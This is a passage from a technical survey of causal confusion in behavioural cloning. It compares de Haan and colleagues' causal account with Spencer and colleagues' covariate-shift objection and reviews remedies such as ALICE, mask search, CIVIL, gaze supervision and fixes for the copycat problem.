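Real inputs are rarely correlated so exactly, but they can come close. De Haan and colleagues measured this in MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert's previous action alone carried 0.654 bits of information about its next one, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two variables the expert used.

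**Training loss does not show which inputs a policy uses.** The cloning loss depends only on the predicted actions, so two policies that predict equally well get the same loss whatever inputs they use. Held-out recordings don't help, because they contain the same correlations. If the predictions differ a little, the losses can differ too. In the brake example, the policy that uses the pedestrian gets a lower loss, but only because of 50 steps in 1,000.

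The usual statistical test for causes, which checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous step is known, fails on recordings from MountainCar. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled them all out as causes, and the nuisance feature scored highest. The test fails because the car's position follows exactly from its previous position, speed and action, so it adds no information once those are known. This breaks an assumption called faithfulness, under which variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. De Haan and colleagues therefore looked for the causes by intervention, running candidate policies or questioning the expert.

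**Deployment breaks only the correlations that are not causal.** Once the policy is driving, the light reflects the policy's own previous action rather than a competent driver's. A competent driver would still respond to a pedestrian in the same way. This argument assumes that the expert's rule applies unchanged in the new setting and that the learner can see everything the rule depends on. A cup that is heavier but looks the same violates the second assumption.

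**Only a policy that uses the true causes is safe under every shift.** De Haan and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the learner's causal model agrees with the expert's on $p(A \mid do(X))$ for every setting of the inputs, and both models are faithful. Intervening on the inputs cuts all arrows into them, so an input has an arrow to the action exactly when it still affects the action. The two models therefore have the same arrows from inputs to action.

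That result applies to policies that must cope with every change. A policy that uses a nuisance feature may still cope with all the changes it actually encounters, as a light-copying policy would if somebody else always worked the brake. A policy that uses the right inputs may also fail, because it may respond wrongly to values it has never seen. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) cloned experts that steered simulated walking robots through mazes, using only the inputs that their causal analysis allowed. The cloned policy reached 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot, which needs more than 1,000 steps to get through, it reached 30.8%. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of drift that DAgger addresses.

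### The 2019 experiments

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, they cloned the expert twice, with identical networks and the same recordings. In MountainCar and Hopper, one clone also received the expert's previous action as an extra number, while the other received random noise in its place. In the games, one clone saw the previous action as a symbol on the screen, while the other saw the plain screen. The recordings ranged from 100 to 5,000 steps in MountainCar and from 100 to 300,000 in Hopper, and went up to 800,000 in the games.

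Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of recordings grew, while those trained with it needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. The first version of the paper, by de Haan and colleagues, reports that adding the previous action lowered the score from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro, and from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown. Adding it had also lowered the held-out error in Pong, so an engineer choosing between the two policies by that error would have picked the one that scored lower in the game.

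De Haan and colleagues write that all the policies reached near-zero error on held-out steps, but their plots for Pong show a held-out loss roughly between 0.5 and 1.75. The Pong policies still made errors on the expert's own states, and the rival explanation depends on such errors.

Two other methods overcame the problem by letting the policy act during training. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action, though it took about 1,500 episodes. On the Atari games it never did better than chance. DAgger matched the policies that lacked the extra input after hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Both methods bring the training inputs closer to those the policy receives in use, without identifying which inputs are causes, so covariate shift explains their success at least as well as causal confusion does.

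In all five tasks, the experimenters added the same nuisance feature, the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points this out and treats the experiments as cases of a narrower problem, copying the previous action. The 2019 results therefore show that one extra input can ruin a cloned policy, but not how often ordinary inputs, such as a tablecloth or a second object, do the same. De Haan and colleagues also cited earlier driving studies in which adding history made policies worse, but the suspected cause there was again the previous action.

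### The objection that nothing here is confounded

Spencer and colleagues agree that policies fail in this way and call the 2019 paper important, but they reject its causal diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues call the previous step, $Z^t$, a confounder. Pearl's criterion, introduced in the first section, compares $P(a \mid do(s))$ with $P(a \mid s)$. By that criterion, they are correct about the light taken by itself, as the gap between 0.95 and 0.5 shows. But the learner sees the whole frame, including the pedestrian. Given a pedestrian, the driver brakes with probability 1, whether the light came on by itself or a mechanic switched it on. The two probabilities are therefore equal for the whole frame, so there is no confounding.

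Cloning recovers the expert's behaviour if the learner observes everything the expert uses and has unlimited data that include every combination of inputs. In the brake example, the 25 frames with a pedestrian and no light are enough to refute the light rule, provided the network can use them. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame the failures on too little data or on a policy class that cannot represent the expert. Such a policy has to make some errors, and they accumulate where they do the most harm, because the policy relies on an input that predicts well in the recordings but feeds the policy's own mistakes back to it at test time. They also note that the previous action is often a legitimate input, since smooth control depends on it, as when a driver gradually eases off the brake.

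Extending the brake example shows how a restricted policy produces the failure. Suppose the network recognises pedestrians correctly in only 90% of frames, with independent errors. When the light is off, the odds that the driver brakes are 25 to 475, or 1 to 19. Detecting a pedestrian multiplies those odds by 9, to 9 to 19, but the probability of braking is still only 0.32, so the likelier action in the recordings is not to brake. By the same calculation, if the light is on and the network detects nobody, the likelier action is to go on braking. The most accurate deterministic policy therefore brakes exactly when the light is on, whatever the detector's output. More recordings of the same kind will not change this, but a better detector will. Once its accuracy passes 95%, the most accurate policy switches abruptly to using only the detector.

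If one masks the dashboard, the network has only its detector. Its error on the recordings doubles from 5% to 10%, but its error on the road drops from 50% to 10%, and it brakes within two steps for 99% of pedestrians. This is the same reversal that the Pong policies showed, with more information giving a lower loss and worse behaviour. No variable is hidden from the camera in this example, so Spencer and colleagues are right about where the fault lies. De Haan and colleagues are also right that the policy relies on an effect of braking, and that removing the effect from the input cures it. (A policy that samples its actions from the fitted probabilities would do better than the deterministic one. It would start braking with a probability of about 0.29 at each step, and so arrive a few steps late.)

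Spencer and colleagues also reran standard benchmarks with 25 expert demonstrations per task and seven random seeds. They report that, with stronger optimisation and a different network, cloning gave reasonable results on tasks where other papers had found it weak. The table gives the average rewards for the tasks on which they also tried adding the previous action to the policy's inputs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
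|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

MountainCar is the only task in the table that de Haan and colleagues had also used, and there the previous action no longer hurts performance. An expert run takes about 100 steps, so 25 demonstrations amount to some 2,500 steps, within the range of the 2019 experiment. More data is therefore not the whole explanation, and the better training probably mattered. In Walker2d and Ant, the previous action lowered the average reward by 17% and 13%, though the spread between runs was larger than either drop. For Hopper, Spencer and colleagues report cloning only without the previous action. They did not rerun the Atari games, where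 the policies have to work from images and the damage in Pong was severe. The table is therefore good evidence that the effect isn't inevitable when the inputs are a few clean numbers, but weak evidence about policies that use camera images.

Spencer and colleagues name two causes, too little data and a restricted policy class. Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first. In the driving and robotics studies they review, adding past observations to the policy's input improved the fit to held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward, so the policies were not overfitting in the ordinary sense. The extended brake example shows the same pattern, and there the cause is the restricted policy class. That seems the better explanation for results of this kind.

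### Three regimes, and a remedy without the expert

The harm from a restricted policy depends on what the recordings cover. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes and illustrate them with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, and the engineer can drive the error on the recordings to zero with enough data and a flexible enough network. Spencer and colleagues place the common benchmarks in this regime and argue that this makes them poor tests of methods meant to fix covariate shift.

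In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, so some error $\epsilon$ remains. But the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner will reach, so the density ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. The previous section's intermediate bound, $\min(TCu\epsilon,\, T^2\epsilon)$, covers this case. Its first term follows from writing the learner's average error on its own states as a sum over states weighted by $d_\pi(s)$. Replacing that weight with its upper bound, $C\,d_E(s)$, gives $C$ times the error on the expert's states, and each error adds at most $u$ to the performance gap.

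The light-copying policy falls in this regime. It meets a pedestrian with the light off at 500 of its 1,000 steps, and the driver did so at 25, so $C = 20$. If each step of disagreement counts as 1, an error of 0.05 on the recording gives a bound of $1{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.05 = 1{,}000$ steps. The policy actually disagrees with the driver at 500 steps, because only half of its errors on the recording occur in the situation that becomes more common.

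The hard regime also has a restricted policy class, but the learner reaches some states that never occur in the recordings, so the density ratio is infinite. The loss can then grow with $T^2$, and Spencer and colleagues see no alternative to asking the expert again, as DAgger does.

For the middle regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It needs the original recordings and a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest variant runs the current policy $\pi_k$ in the simulator, finds out which states it visits, and then retrains on the recordings with those states weighted more heavily:

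$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{d_{\pi_k}(s)}{d_E(s)}\;\ell(\pi(s),a)\right].$$

The new policy visits different states, so the weights have to change too. ALICE repeats the cycle and adds up the losses from all rounds, much as DAgger combines the data from its rounds.

In the brake example, the first round gives each of the 25 frames with a pedestrian and no light a weight of 20, for a total of 500. The 475 frames with neither pedestrian nor light also total 500, and frames with the light on get zero weight. The light is off in every frame that still counts, so it is uninformative, and the network does best by following its detector. If the new policy still copies the light whenever it is on, it will brake for the first pedestrian and never release the brake. The next round then puts weight on the 25 frames in which the pedestrian has left and the light is still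 on. After both rounds, the policy always follows its detector. Its agreement with the recording has fallen from 95% to 90%, but its agreement with the driver on the road has risen from 50% to 90%.

The guarantee for this variant is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + Tu(\epsilon+\gamma),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the reweighted error and $\gamma$ the error in estimating the density ratio. The factor $C$ has gone. With perfect weights the bound for the brake example is $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$ steps, which is exactly what the final policy loses. A second variant compares the states that follow the learner's and the expert's actions instead of the actions themselves. It can do without a bounded density ratio, but it requires that the learner can get back to expert-like states in a single step. A third combines the two.

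Whether ALICE helps depends on $\gamma$. In the brake example, the weights were perfect because they distinguished frames with a pedestrian from frames without one, which the network does badly. If the weights come from the same 90% detector, they scale up its false alarms along with the real pedestrians. With the light off, the recording has about 22 frames with a correctly detected pedestrian and 47 with a false alarm. Multiplying both groups by the same weight can't change which is larger, so copying the light remains the best fit. More generally, Tagor and colleagues prove that if the weights depend only on what the policy observes, and the policy can choose its action separately for each observation, then no reweighting changes the best policy. ALICE therefore helps when the simulator, or whatever else supplies the weights, distinguishes situations that the policy confuses.

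Spencer and colleagues don't show that ALICE beats cloning. Cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of the benchmarks they tried, which left little to improve. Their case for ALICE rests on the theorems and on the conjecture that many real robots fall in the middle regime.

### What the two sides still disagree about

The two groups were in contact, and each thanks members of the other in its paper for discussion or feedback. They agree on more than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues say that relying on nuisance features does no harm while the training and test distributions are the same, so they too hold that failure requires covariate shift. They also say that they had validated their remedy only in simplified settings. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with infinite data if a cause of the expert's actions is hidden from the learner. They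 add that when an expert is available to answer questions, De Haan and colleagues' 2019 remedy can need far fewer answers than DAgger.

Later papers from both sides of the dispute agree that the learner in the 2019 experiments was not missing any information. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier work as assuming a fully observed state, and counts Spencer and colleagues among those who discuss the same problem under another name. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the objection, describes the 2019 paper as being about covariate shift rather than missing information.

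Usage now mostly follows the same distinction. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) keeps "causal confusion" as the general term and distinguishes two sources of it, observed nuisance variables and unobserved confounders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that a cloned policy matching the expert exists if there are no unobserved confounders and the policy receives every input to the expert's actions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

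*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) suggests that the hazard that made the driver brake can be treated as a hidden confounder of the light and the next action, even though the hazard is visible in the image in the 2019 setting. This seems reasonable for a network that cannot extract the hazard from the image, since the hazard is then effectively hidden from it.

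Spencer and colleagues are right about the definition, but their consistency result requires recordings that include every combination of inputs. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, while camera images would have to show every object in every place under every light, which no set of demonstrations provides.

The two accounts make different predictions, which several experiments could test. One is to enlarge the network and the recordings while keeping the nuisance feature in the input. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the handicap should disappear once the network can represent the expert and the recordings include the input combinations that distinguish the nuisance feature from the real causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues allow that the handicap may last until somebody intervenes. The MountainCar results supported Spencer and colleagues' objection. The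 obvious next test is Pong with a stronger network and better optimisation, which neither group ran.

Reward alone would not show why a policy improved, so such a test should also measure reliance directly. It can change only the light or the printed move in a recorded frame and check whether the policy's action changes. Because the policy acts only once, feedback cannot affect the result. If reliance falls as more recordings are added, that would point to a shortage of data. If it falls only with a better network, that would point to the policy class. If it persists in both cases, that would suggest that the recordings never contained the information needed to tell the inputs apart.

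Such recordings are easy to construct. Suppose the recorder stores each frame a moment after the pedal moves. Then the light is already on in the first frame with a pedestrian, and already off in the first frame without one. The light rule and the pedestrian rule both agree with the driver on 100% of steps. A perfect detector doesn't help, because the loss is zero under either rule, and ALICE has no frames to reweight. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that learned the light rule never brakes. Telling the two rules apart requires a new kind of evidence, such as how the driver responds when somebody else switches the light.

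The last difference concerns changes that the policy doesn't cause, such as a toy appearing beside the cup. ALICE runs the learner in a simulator of the original environment. If no toy appears there, ALICE gives no weight to frames with a toy, and a policy that passes every closed-loop test may still reach for the toy in a real kitchen. Spencer and colleagues better explain why a policy gets stuck repeating its own mistakes, but only the criterion of de Haan and colleagues covers the toy, because a policy that responds only to the cup lifts it the same way with or without the toy.

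## Finding or teaching which inputs the expert acts on

If a toy stood just to the left of the cup in every demonstration, the recordings alone could not show which of the two the operator acted on. The usual statistical test for causes failed on MountainCar, and de Haan and colleagues expect it to fail often. For example, in a task with a fixed goal, the goal at each step is fully determined by the goal one step earlier, so the test would rule it out as a cause even though the expert acts on it throughout.

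The missing information has to come from elsewhere. An engineer can intervene on the inputs and observe what happens, or the demonstrator can indicate which inputs mattered.

### Searching over masks

With $n$ inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ hypotheses about what the expert acts on. De Haan and colleagues write each hypothesis as a mask $G$, a list of $n$ ones and zeros in which a one keeps the input and a zero hides it. They train a single network $f_\phi$ for all the masks at once, drawing masks at random during training:

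$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,A)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big].$$

The product $X\odot G$ sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero, and it can learn a different rule for each mask. After training, fixing $G$ gives the policy $\pi_G$, which uses only the inputs that $G$ keeps.

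All of this uses only the recordings, so it can't show which mask is right. For that, the engineer runs the policies. The search starts with all masks equally likely and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$, where $w$ holds one weight per input.
2. Run $\pi_G$ for one episode and record the total return $R_G$.
3. Refit $w$ by linear regression of the returns on the masks tried so far.

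At the end, the policy keeps the inputs with positive weights.

We can add a third input, the windscreen wipers, to the driving example from the previous section, in which the network recognises pedestrians in 90% of frames. Over 1,000 steps, the car earns a point for each step on which it brakes for a pedestrian or keeps going on a clear road. Suppose the network has learned the most accurate rule for each of the eight masks. Because the wipers are irrelevant to braking, the eight masks reduce to four cases.

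| Inputs kept (with or without wipers) | Average return | Return according to the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 900 | 800 |
| Pedestrian and light | 500 | 600 |
| Neither | 500 | 600 |
| Light | 500 | 400 |

The regression gives the pedestrian a weight of 200, the light −200 and the wipers 0. The fit is off by 100 points on every mask, but it still ranks the right mask first. The linear model saves time because 30 inputs give about a billion masks, while the regression has only 31 numbers to estimate.

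When no return is available but the expert can answer questions, de Haan and colleagues run the mixture of all the policies, pick out the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do in those states. They then score each mask by how well its policy matches the answers. In the example, the useful frames are those where the detector and the light imply different actions. If the light carries no information about pedestrians during these runs, the pedestrian policy is right on about 18 of every 20 such frames and the light policy on about two. DAgger needs more labels because it uses them to train the policy, whereas this method uses them only to choose among existing policies.

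In MountainCar and Hopper, searching by return took tens of episodes to come close to the score of a policy trained without the nuisance feature, and the final mask kept exactly the true causes. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Querying the expert also found the right mask in both tasks, with far fewer labels than DAgger, but the resulting policies closed only part of the gap to the policy trained without the nuisance feature. De Haan and colleagues also tried inferring likely masks from the recordings before the search. This gave an early advantage on MountainCar and little or none on Hopper, as one would expect if the recordings hold little of the relevant information.

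For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers (30 or 50 here), each meant to capture a separate aspect of the scene. The compression itself lowered scores somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, searching by return then produced a policy that matched one trained on compressed frames without the printed move, and in Enduro it improved on the confounded policy. Querying the expert was ineffective on all the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. A Pong policy, for example, can agree with the expert on most frames and still miss the ball.

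### When one input mixes a cause with a nuisance feature

Masking requires disentangled inputs, meaning that each input describes a separate factor of the scene. Suppose the policy receives only the sum and difference of the pedestrian signal $p$ and the light signal $l$. It needs both $p+l$ and $p-l$ to work out $p$, but together they also reveal $l$, so no mask can keep the pedestrian signal and remove the light signal.

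De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to the three inputs in MountainCar, so that each new input was a blend of the old ones. The return in MountainCar is minus the number of steps taken. After 30 episodes of search, the return was −145 with blended inputs and −137 with separate ones, so blending added 8 steps. After 20 expert queries, the returns were −165 and −140, so blending added 25 steps.

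Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the method doesn't need disentangled inputs. They applied the mask search to ACT, a robot policy that predicts chunks of actions, and masked the 153,600 features that an ordinary image network produces. One simulated arm had to pass a red cube to another. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration and were removed at test time. Plain ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while the masked version's fell from 96% to 82%. With a random mask, success without the extra cubes was 48%, so about two fifths of the gain over plain ACT didn't depend on the search.

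Their proof shows that the expert's rule is well defined even when its inputs influence each other, but it doesn't cover a single input that contains both a cause and a nuisance feature, which is what the rotation produced. The experiment may have worked because features of this kind stay tied to locations in the image, so a cube in the corner mostly affects different features than the red cube does. The experiment is also an odd case of causal confusion, because the six cubes never moved during training and so could not have correlated with the actions. Plain ACT may have responded badly to an unfamiliar table, or it may have used the cubes as landmarks.

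Scoring by return works only if the episodes break the misleading correlation. This happens automatically with the brake light because the policy's own actions control it, but with a toy beside the cup, somebody has to move the toy in some of the scoring episodes.

Inputs that matter only occasionally are harder to identify. If the driver checks the mirror only before changing lanes and no scoring episode includes a lane change, the mirror's weight comes out near zero and it is kept or dropped by chance. The linear model can also mislead because it gives each input one weight regardless of which other inputs the policy receives. Suppose the mirror raises the return from 800 to 900 for a policy that also receives the lane markings, but lowers it from 500 to 300 for one that doesn't. Averaged over the four masks, the mirror lowers the return by 50 points, so the regression initially gives it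 a negative weight. That weight should rise as the search concentrates on masks with the lane markings, but it may not turn positive in time. If the final mask keeps the mirror, the policy receives it at every step and may rely on it when it shouldn't.

### Randomising only the starting state

The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* only requires the engineer to control how each demonstration starts. It doesn't need a reward or an expert who answers questions.

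Later in a run, almost everything correlates with everything else, because it all shares a past. The first moment is different if the engineer draws the starting state at random. A dependence between part of that state and something else must then be an effect of that part of the state. The method uses this to test each factor $O^i$ of the observation. It keeps the factor if some state variable $S^k$ is statistically dependent both on the factor and on one of the expert's actions in the first $H$ steps:

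$$S^k_1 \not\perp O^i_1 \quad\text{and}\quad S^k_1 \not\perp A_t \ \text{ for some } t\le H.$$

If no state variable meets both conditions, the method masks the factor throughout the run. This is because an input the expert uses should carry information about the state, so a change in the state should show up in both the input and the actions.

Suppose 1,000 drives each start with a pedestrian on the road or not, at random, and with the brake light on or off, also at random. The image of the pedestrian and the braking both depend on whether a pedestrian is there, so the test keeps the image. The light in the first frame does not depend on the state, so the test masks it.

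The paper proves that, with unlimited demonstrations and starting states that cover every possibility, the test almost surely never masks an input that the expert acts on. The proof assumes that the expert's rule stays the same over time, that the expert reacts within $H$ steps and uses only inputs that reflect the state, and that some technical smoothness conditions hold. But the test may keep inputs that the expert ignores. It would keep a pedestrian's shadow, for example, because the shadow and the braking both depend on where the pedestrian is. With a limited number of demonstrations, the test may also mask an input that matters only occasionally. If the mirror affects the driver's actions in 1% of starting states, the dependence may be too weak to reach the test's threshold.

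The experiments used two simulated tasks in which the image showed the previous action. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, a coloured square in the corner indicated the action. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, the position of a red dot indicated it. The expert supplied 1,000 demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, and a β-VAE trained on random behaviour separated the factors. The masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. On CartPole it approached the performance of a policy trained with a white patch over the square, but on Reacher a gap remained, which the paper attributes to imperfect separation of the factors.

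Both nuisance features were favourable cases because they showed a random number in the first frame. To get similar randomness with a toy on a table, the engineer would have to place the cup and the toy independently at the start of each demonstration. That would also break the correlation between them in the recordings, so ordinary cloning would gain much of the benefit without a mask. The mask is more useful for a feature like the brake light, which starts to correlate with the driver's actions again one step later.

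### Having the demonstrator point out what matters

A person who has just picked up a cup usually knows that the bowl beside it was irrelevant. *CIVIL* collects that knowledge along with the demonstrations. Before starting, the person sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, so that a camera can track their positions. While steering the robot, they also describe what they are attending to, for example by saying "pick up the cup". A segmentation model finds the marked and mentioned objects in each image, and the software blacks out everything else. It also paints over the markers so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

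Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder $f$ turns the robot's joint state $x$ and the blacked-out image $y'$ into a short list of features, and a policy $\pi$ predicts the person's action $u$ from them. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(u \mid x, f(x,y'))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log h(b \mid f(x,y')_{\text{explicit}})\big],$$

where $b$ holds the marker positions. In the experiments $h$ is the identity, so the second term simply trains some of the features to equal those positions. The remaining features are free to capture things that a marker can't convey, such as whether a lamp is on. In the second phase, another encoder $c$ learns to produce the same features from the full image $y$, by minimising $\sum\|f(x,y')-c(x,y)\|^2$. The finished robot therefore needs no markers, speech or segmentation.

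In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block that lay on the left or right of the table in all the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle as well, while five other methods did so less than 20% of the time. Some of that difference may come from extra training images rather than from learning causes. CIVIL also trained its second encoder on images of randomly arranged tables, with the block's position supplied, so the encoder could have learned about blocks in the middle from those.

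A study measured how much markers and speech slowed down ten users teaching a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests after training on seven minutes of demonstrations with markers and speech, while behavioural cloning succeeded in about 40% after training on seven minutes of ordinary ones. Much of the difference came from picking up the cup, which cloning failed to do in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%. Eight of the ten users had dealt with robots before, so complete novices might find the extra steps harder.

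CIVIL depends on the person remembering to mention everything relevant. If someone teaches a robot to pour tea and forgets to mention the lamp that shows whether the kettle is ready, the software blacks out the lamp, and the second phase trains the robot to ignore it. People are most likely to forget a cue that matters only occasionally. Naming an irrelevant object does less damage, because the object just stays in the image, as in ordinary cloning. The boxes are also coarse. A box around a bowl includes whatever is in the bowl, and a box around a cup doesn't indicate whether the cup's colour matters.

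### Recording where the demonstrator looks

Gaze requires no explanation from the person and can change from frame to frame. A driver who looks in the mirror only before changing lanes marks it as relevant only then, which a fixed mask cannot do.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze with an eye tracker while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator. For each frame $i$, they build a heat map from the gaze points $(x,y)$ in that frame and its neighbours:

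$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal{N}\big((x_{i+j},y_{i+j}),\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big).$$

Each gaze point contributes a round blob that gets weaker and wider with distance in time. After rescaling this map to values between 0 and 1, they call it $g_i$ and add a term to the cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{bc}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i}\big\|\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\big\|_F^2,$$

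where $N$ is the number of frames and $M$ the number of values in each map. Here $\psi(o_i)$ is the output of the network's last image layer, and $\phi$ turns it into a map of how active the network is in each part of the image. The extra term rewards activity where the person looked and discourages it elsewhere. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

In theory, the policy is robust to any change in the nuisance features if those features don't affect gaze and one can recover the network's features exactly from the gaze map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts do get distracted, and that features that encode only gaze would carry too little information to act on. So the guarantee doesn't cover the method as they use it.

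They tested it on 15 Atari games, with 1,160 minutes of play. Averaged over the games, it improved on plain cloning by 13.0% on the normal screen and by 27.1% with the previous move printed on the screen. But the printed move still did harm. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the printed move scored below plain cloning on the normal screen, and in RoadRunner and UpNDown gaze made almost no difference to the score with the printed move. The loss only discourages activity around the printed move, so some of the information can still reach the policy. In the driving simulator, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.9 on familiar routes and from 17.0 to 25.6 on unfamiliar ones.

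The largest robot test is *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 12,000 demonstrations with gaze recordings from 20 people and trained π0.5 to direct its attention where the operator had looked. Over 18 real tasks, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gain was similar in familiar scenes (55.8% to 66.8%) and in scenes with moved objects, new distractors or other changes (40.3% to 50.3%). Gaze therefore made the policy better at the tasks, but its success rate still fell by about 16 percentage points when the scene changed, as it had without gaze.

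On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also compared real gaze with substitutes. The success rate was 59.5% without a gaze term and 73.5% with real gaze. Replacing real gaze with a network's prediction of where people would look gave 67.2%, which kept more than half of the gain without eye tracking. Spreading attention evenly over the image reduced the success rate to 49.5%, so the benefit depends on where the term directs attention. A very strong gaze term reduced the success rate to 38.0%.

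The harm from a glance at something irrelevant depends on how long the glance lasts. With the Atari setting of $\alpha=0.7$ and a long window, a one-frame glance at a billboard gets about 18% of the heat map's weight in that frame. A five-frame glance gets about 60% in its middle frame, and the loss then trains the network to attend to the billboard. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the player was distracted, so such errors are rarer in their data than they would be in a busy workshop. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that the device people use to give demonstrations also changes where they look, and therefore how useful their gaze is for training.

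People can also use things they aren't looking at, such as a lane edge in peripheral vision, and the loss discourages the network from using them. Gaze doesn't help either when the change affects what the person looked at. In a Lego assembly task, *ActGaze* (2026), which learns where to look by intervening on the images, raised success among scattered bricks from 13 to 15 out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Under strong new lighting, the policy succeeded 11 times out of 20 with or without *ActGaze*.

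Finally, gaze shows which part of an image matters, but not which moment. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem. A policy that receives several frames can infer the previous action from how the scene moved between them, even if it attends only to what the expert looked at.

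## Policies that repeat the previous action

A driver waiting at a red light has a foot on the brake, and a tenth of a second later it is almost certainly still there. Most skilled movement is similarly smooth, so the last action predicts the next one very well. A cloned policy can exploit this by predicting each action from the previous one and largely ignoring the scene. Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem in 2020, and they consider it the most frequent form of causal confusion. The brake light was one case of it. Once the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so if the car is stopped, the policy keeps it stopped.

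### How a stack of frames reveals the last action

De Haan and colleagues supplied the previous action on purpose, but a policy can also recover it from video. Engineers often give a policy the last few camera frames together, because one still image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Suppose each action moves a gripper by a commanded distance, so that its position follows $x_t = x_{t-1} + a_{t-1}$. Then two frames are enough to work out the action:

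$$a_{t-1} = x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

A network that receives the frames as extra colour channels can subtract one from the other in its first layer, and the difference image shows which way the gripper moved. If the action is an acceleration, the network needs three frames, because $a_{t-1} = x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$. For a car, though, two identical frames are enough to infer that the brake was probably on.

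Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the past ones are easy to recover. A follow-up by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, adds the condition that the proper rule is hard to learn. If each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, copying has an average error of $\epsilon$ on the recordings, where $\epsilon$ is the share of frames at which the expert's action changes in a way that past actions don't predict. Cloning therefore selects copying over the policy that would drive best whenever that policy's average error on the recordings is larger than $\epsilon$.

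Suppose a driver switches between brake and throttle at 10 of 1,000 frames, always because a traffic light changes. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in 1% of frames. If the network reads the light correctly in 98% of frames, a policy that follows the light is wrong in 2%, twice as often. Combining the previous action with the light doesn't help. The odds of a switch at any frame are 1 to 99, and a reading with 98% accuracy that indicates a switch raises them only to 49 to 99, so repeating the previous action is still the better prediction.

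### Driving policies that got worse with more history

Researchers noticed this problem long before it had a name. Muller and colleagues reported in 2006 that a controller for an off-road vehicle did worse when given past frames along with the current one than with the current frame alone. *ChauffeurNet* (2019), which trained a network for urban driving, addressed the same tendency by randomly hiding the car's past motion during training.

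Wang and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest numbers, from cloning driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and de Haan and colleagues reprinted them. The policy with history predicted held-out driving better than the policy without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But in the game it drove only a little over half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and collided about twice as often (6.49 against 3.38).

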